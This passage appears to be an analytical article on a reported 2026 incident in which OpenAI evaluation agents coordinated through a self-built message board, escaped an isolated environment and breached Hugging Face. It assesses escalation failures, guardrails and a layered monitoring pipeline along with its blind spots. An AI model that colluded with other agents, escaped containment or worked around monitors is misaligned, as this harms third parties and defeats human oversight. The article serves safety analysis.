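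On 27 June the tool raised an alert and the responders found its source, but the on-call staff misinterpreted it and judged that the run could continue. A port sweep is ordinary behaviour in a hacking exercise, so the link to ExploitGym may have made this one look harmless, even though the agents were sweeping OpenAI's own research network. Outsiders can only guess at the staff's reasons, because the report contains essentially none of their reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

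On 5 July, the responders understood much more. They recognised a serious compromise and acted the same day, but their fixes dealt mainly with the store and not with the agents' habit of looking for ways to work together. The agents built another message board within two days of the evaluations resuming.

There is direct evidence of a failure to escalate. OpenAI states that when staff were repairing the store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or appreciate what the communication meant. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had observed its use about six weeks before the repair. It is unclear from the report whether anyone tried to pass this on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

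Better sensors would therefore have helped most after 8 July. Before then, OpenAI's staff already had the facts and mainly needed to pass them to someone with the authority to stop the evaluations.

### Would the production guardrails have detected it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had switched some of them off for the evaluation, which was meant to measure how well the models could hack. The report offers three kinds of test in support, which address different questions.

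In the first, OpenAI found that its product safeguards would flag the models' high-risk answers on ExploitGym. But every ExploitGym task asks for an attack on software, so an agent that followed its instructions would probably set off the same safeguards. The result supports the claim that a commercial customer could not easily have run this exercise, but it does not show that the safeguards can distinguish an authorised attack on a test program from an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but thought the product classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

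OpenAI next tested prevention by running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The effect is large, but it reflects fewer agents misbehaving and doesn't show that a detector caught those that did.

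Only the remaining test directly measured detection of the agents' actions. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. OpenAI ran auto-review on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The report does not give the number of runs. It also omits the false positive rate, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every request for extra permissions would also have done well on this test.

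According to the report, OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it introduced after the incident would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if it had been running in July. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

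The press accounts don't specify which event OpenAI counted as the escape. OpenAI's timeline puts the first internet access after the rebuild about 76 hours before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data, so in the replay OpenAI may have counted time from a later event. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

The replay benefits from hindsight. By August, OpenAI had made its retrospective reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. The engineers who expanded the monitors also knew what had happened, so success on this incident is weaker evidence than success on one they had never examined. The people analysing the replay knew that the alert was genuine, whereas a responder in July would have received it alongside other alerts, some of them false.

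The replay also rests on the assumption that someone would have acted. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents. But after the genuine alert on 27 June, responders had two weeks and a broadly correct explanation, and the run continued. They could have handled an alert on 9 July the same way unless the rules for handling it had also changed.

### New rules for alerts and the first results

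OpenAI's plan changes those rules. When concerning activity is discovered, the monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. For severe alerts, this reverses the default in June, when the run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

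OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, a common baseline for monitoring accounts and networks, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. A new protocol will list behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who may pause a run. The protocol would have required staff to escalate the message board even if nobody had linked it to harm.

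By late October, according to The Tribune, the monitors covered all of OpenAI's own use of Codex. They also covered every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) for models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra in ability. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automatic checks before a person responds, and Diario TI explains how they work:

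1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns inside the model as it runs. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, even if this causes false alarms.
2. A second model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent can read the agent's full history and run code to test an explanation.
4. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it decides whether to alert a person.

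The last stage could expose a faked tool call, because the network log does not depend on the agent's transcript. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If the system draws each item independently, the model has a 5 per cent chance of reviewing any single missed item, and about a 90 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of 45 missed items (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). This sample can reveal what the probes miss, but finding what the reviewing model misses would require people to read some of the items that it passed.

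The monitors have had at least one success outside the replay. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors and responders had to deal with the incident as it happened.

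This is still only one detection. It cannot rule out a recall as low as 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, because monitors with that recall would have a 5 per cent chance of catching any given incident. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not 700 independent tests, because they shared tools and instructions through one message board. A detector that found one agent would probably have found many, and a detector that missed the board could have missed nearly all of them.

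The false positive rate is also unknown, because OpenAI has not published how many port-sweep alerts its hacking evaluations normally produce or how many of them were harmless. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is easier to defend if there were hundreds of these alerts than if there were only a few. If there were hundreds, the new 30-minute rule could also interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

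The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the intrusion, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If companies also recorded each alert, its outcome and how they learned of each incident, researchers could start to calculate precision. Measuring recall would also require reviewing a random sample of runs that raised no alert.
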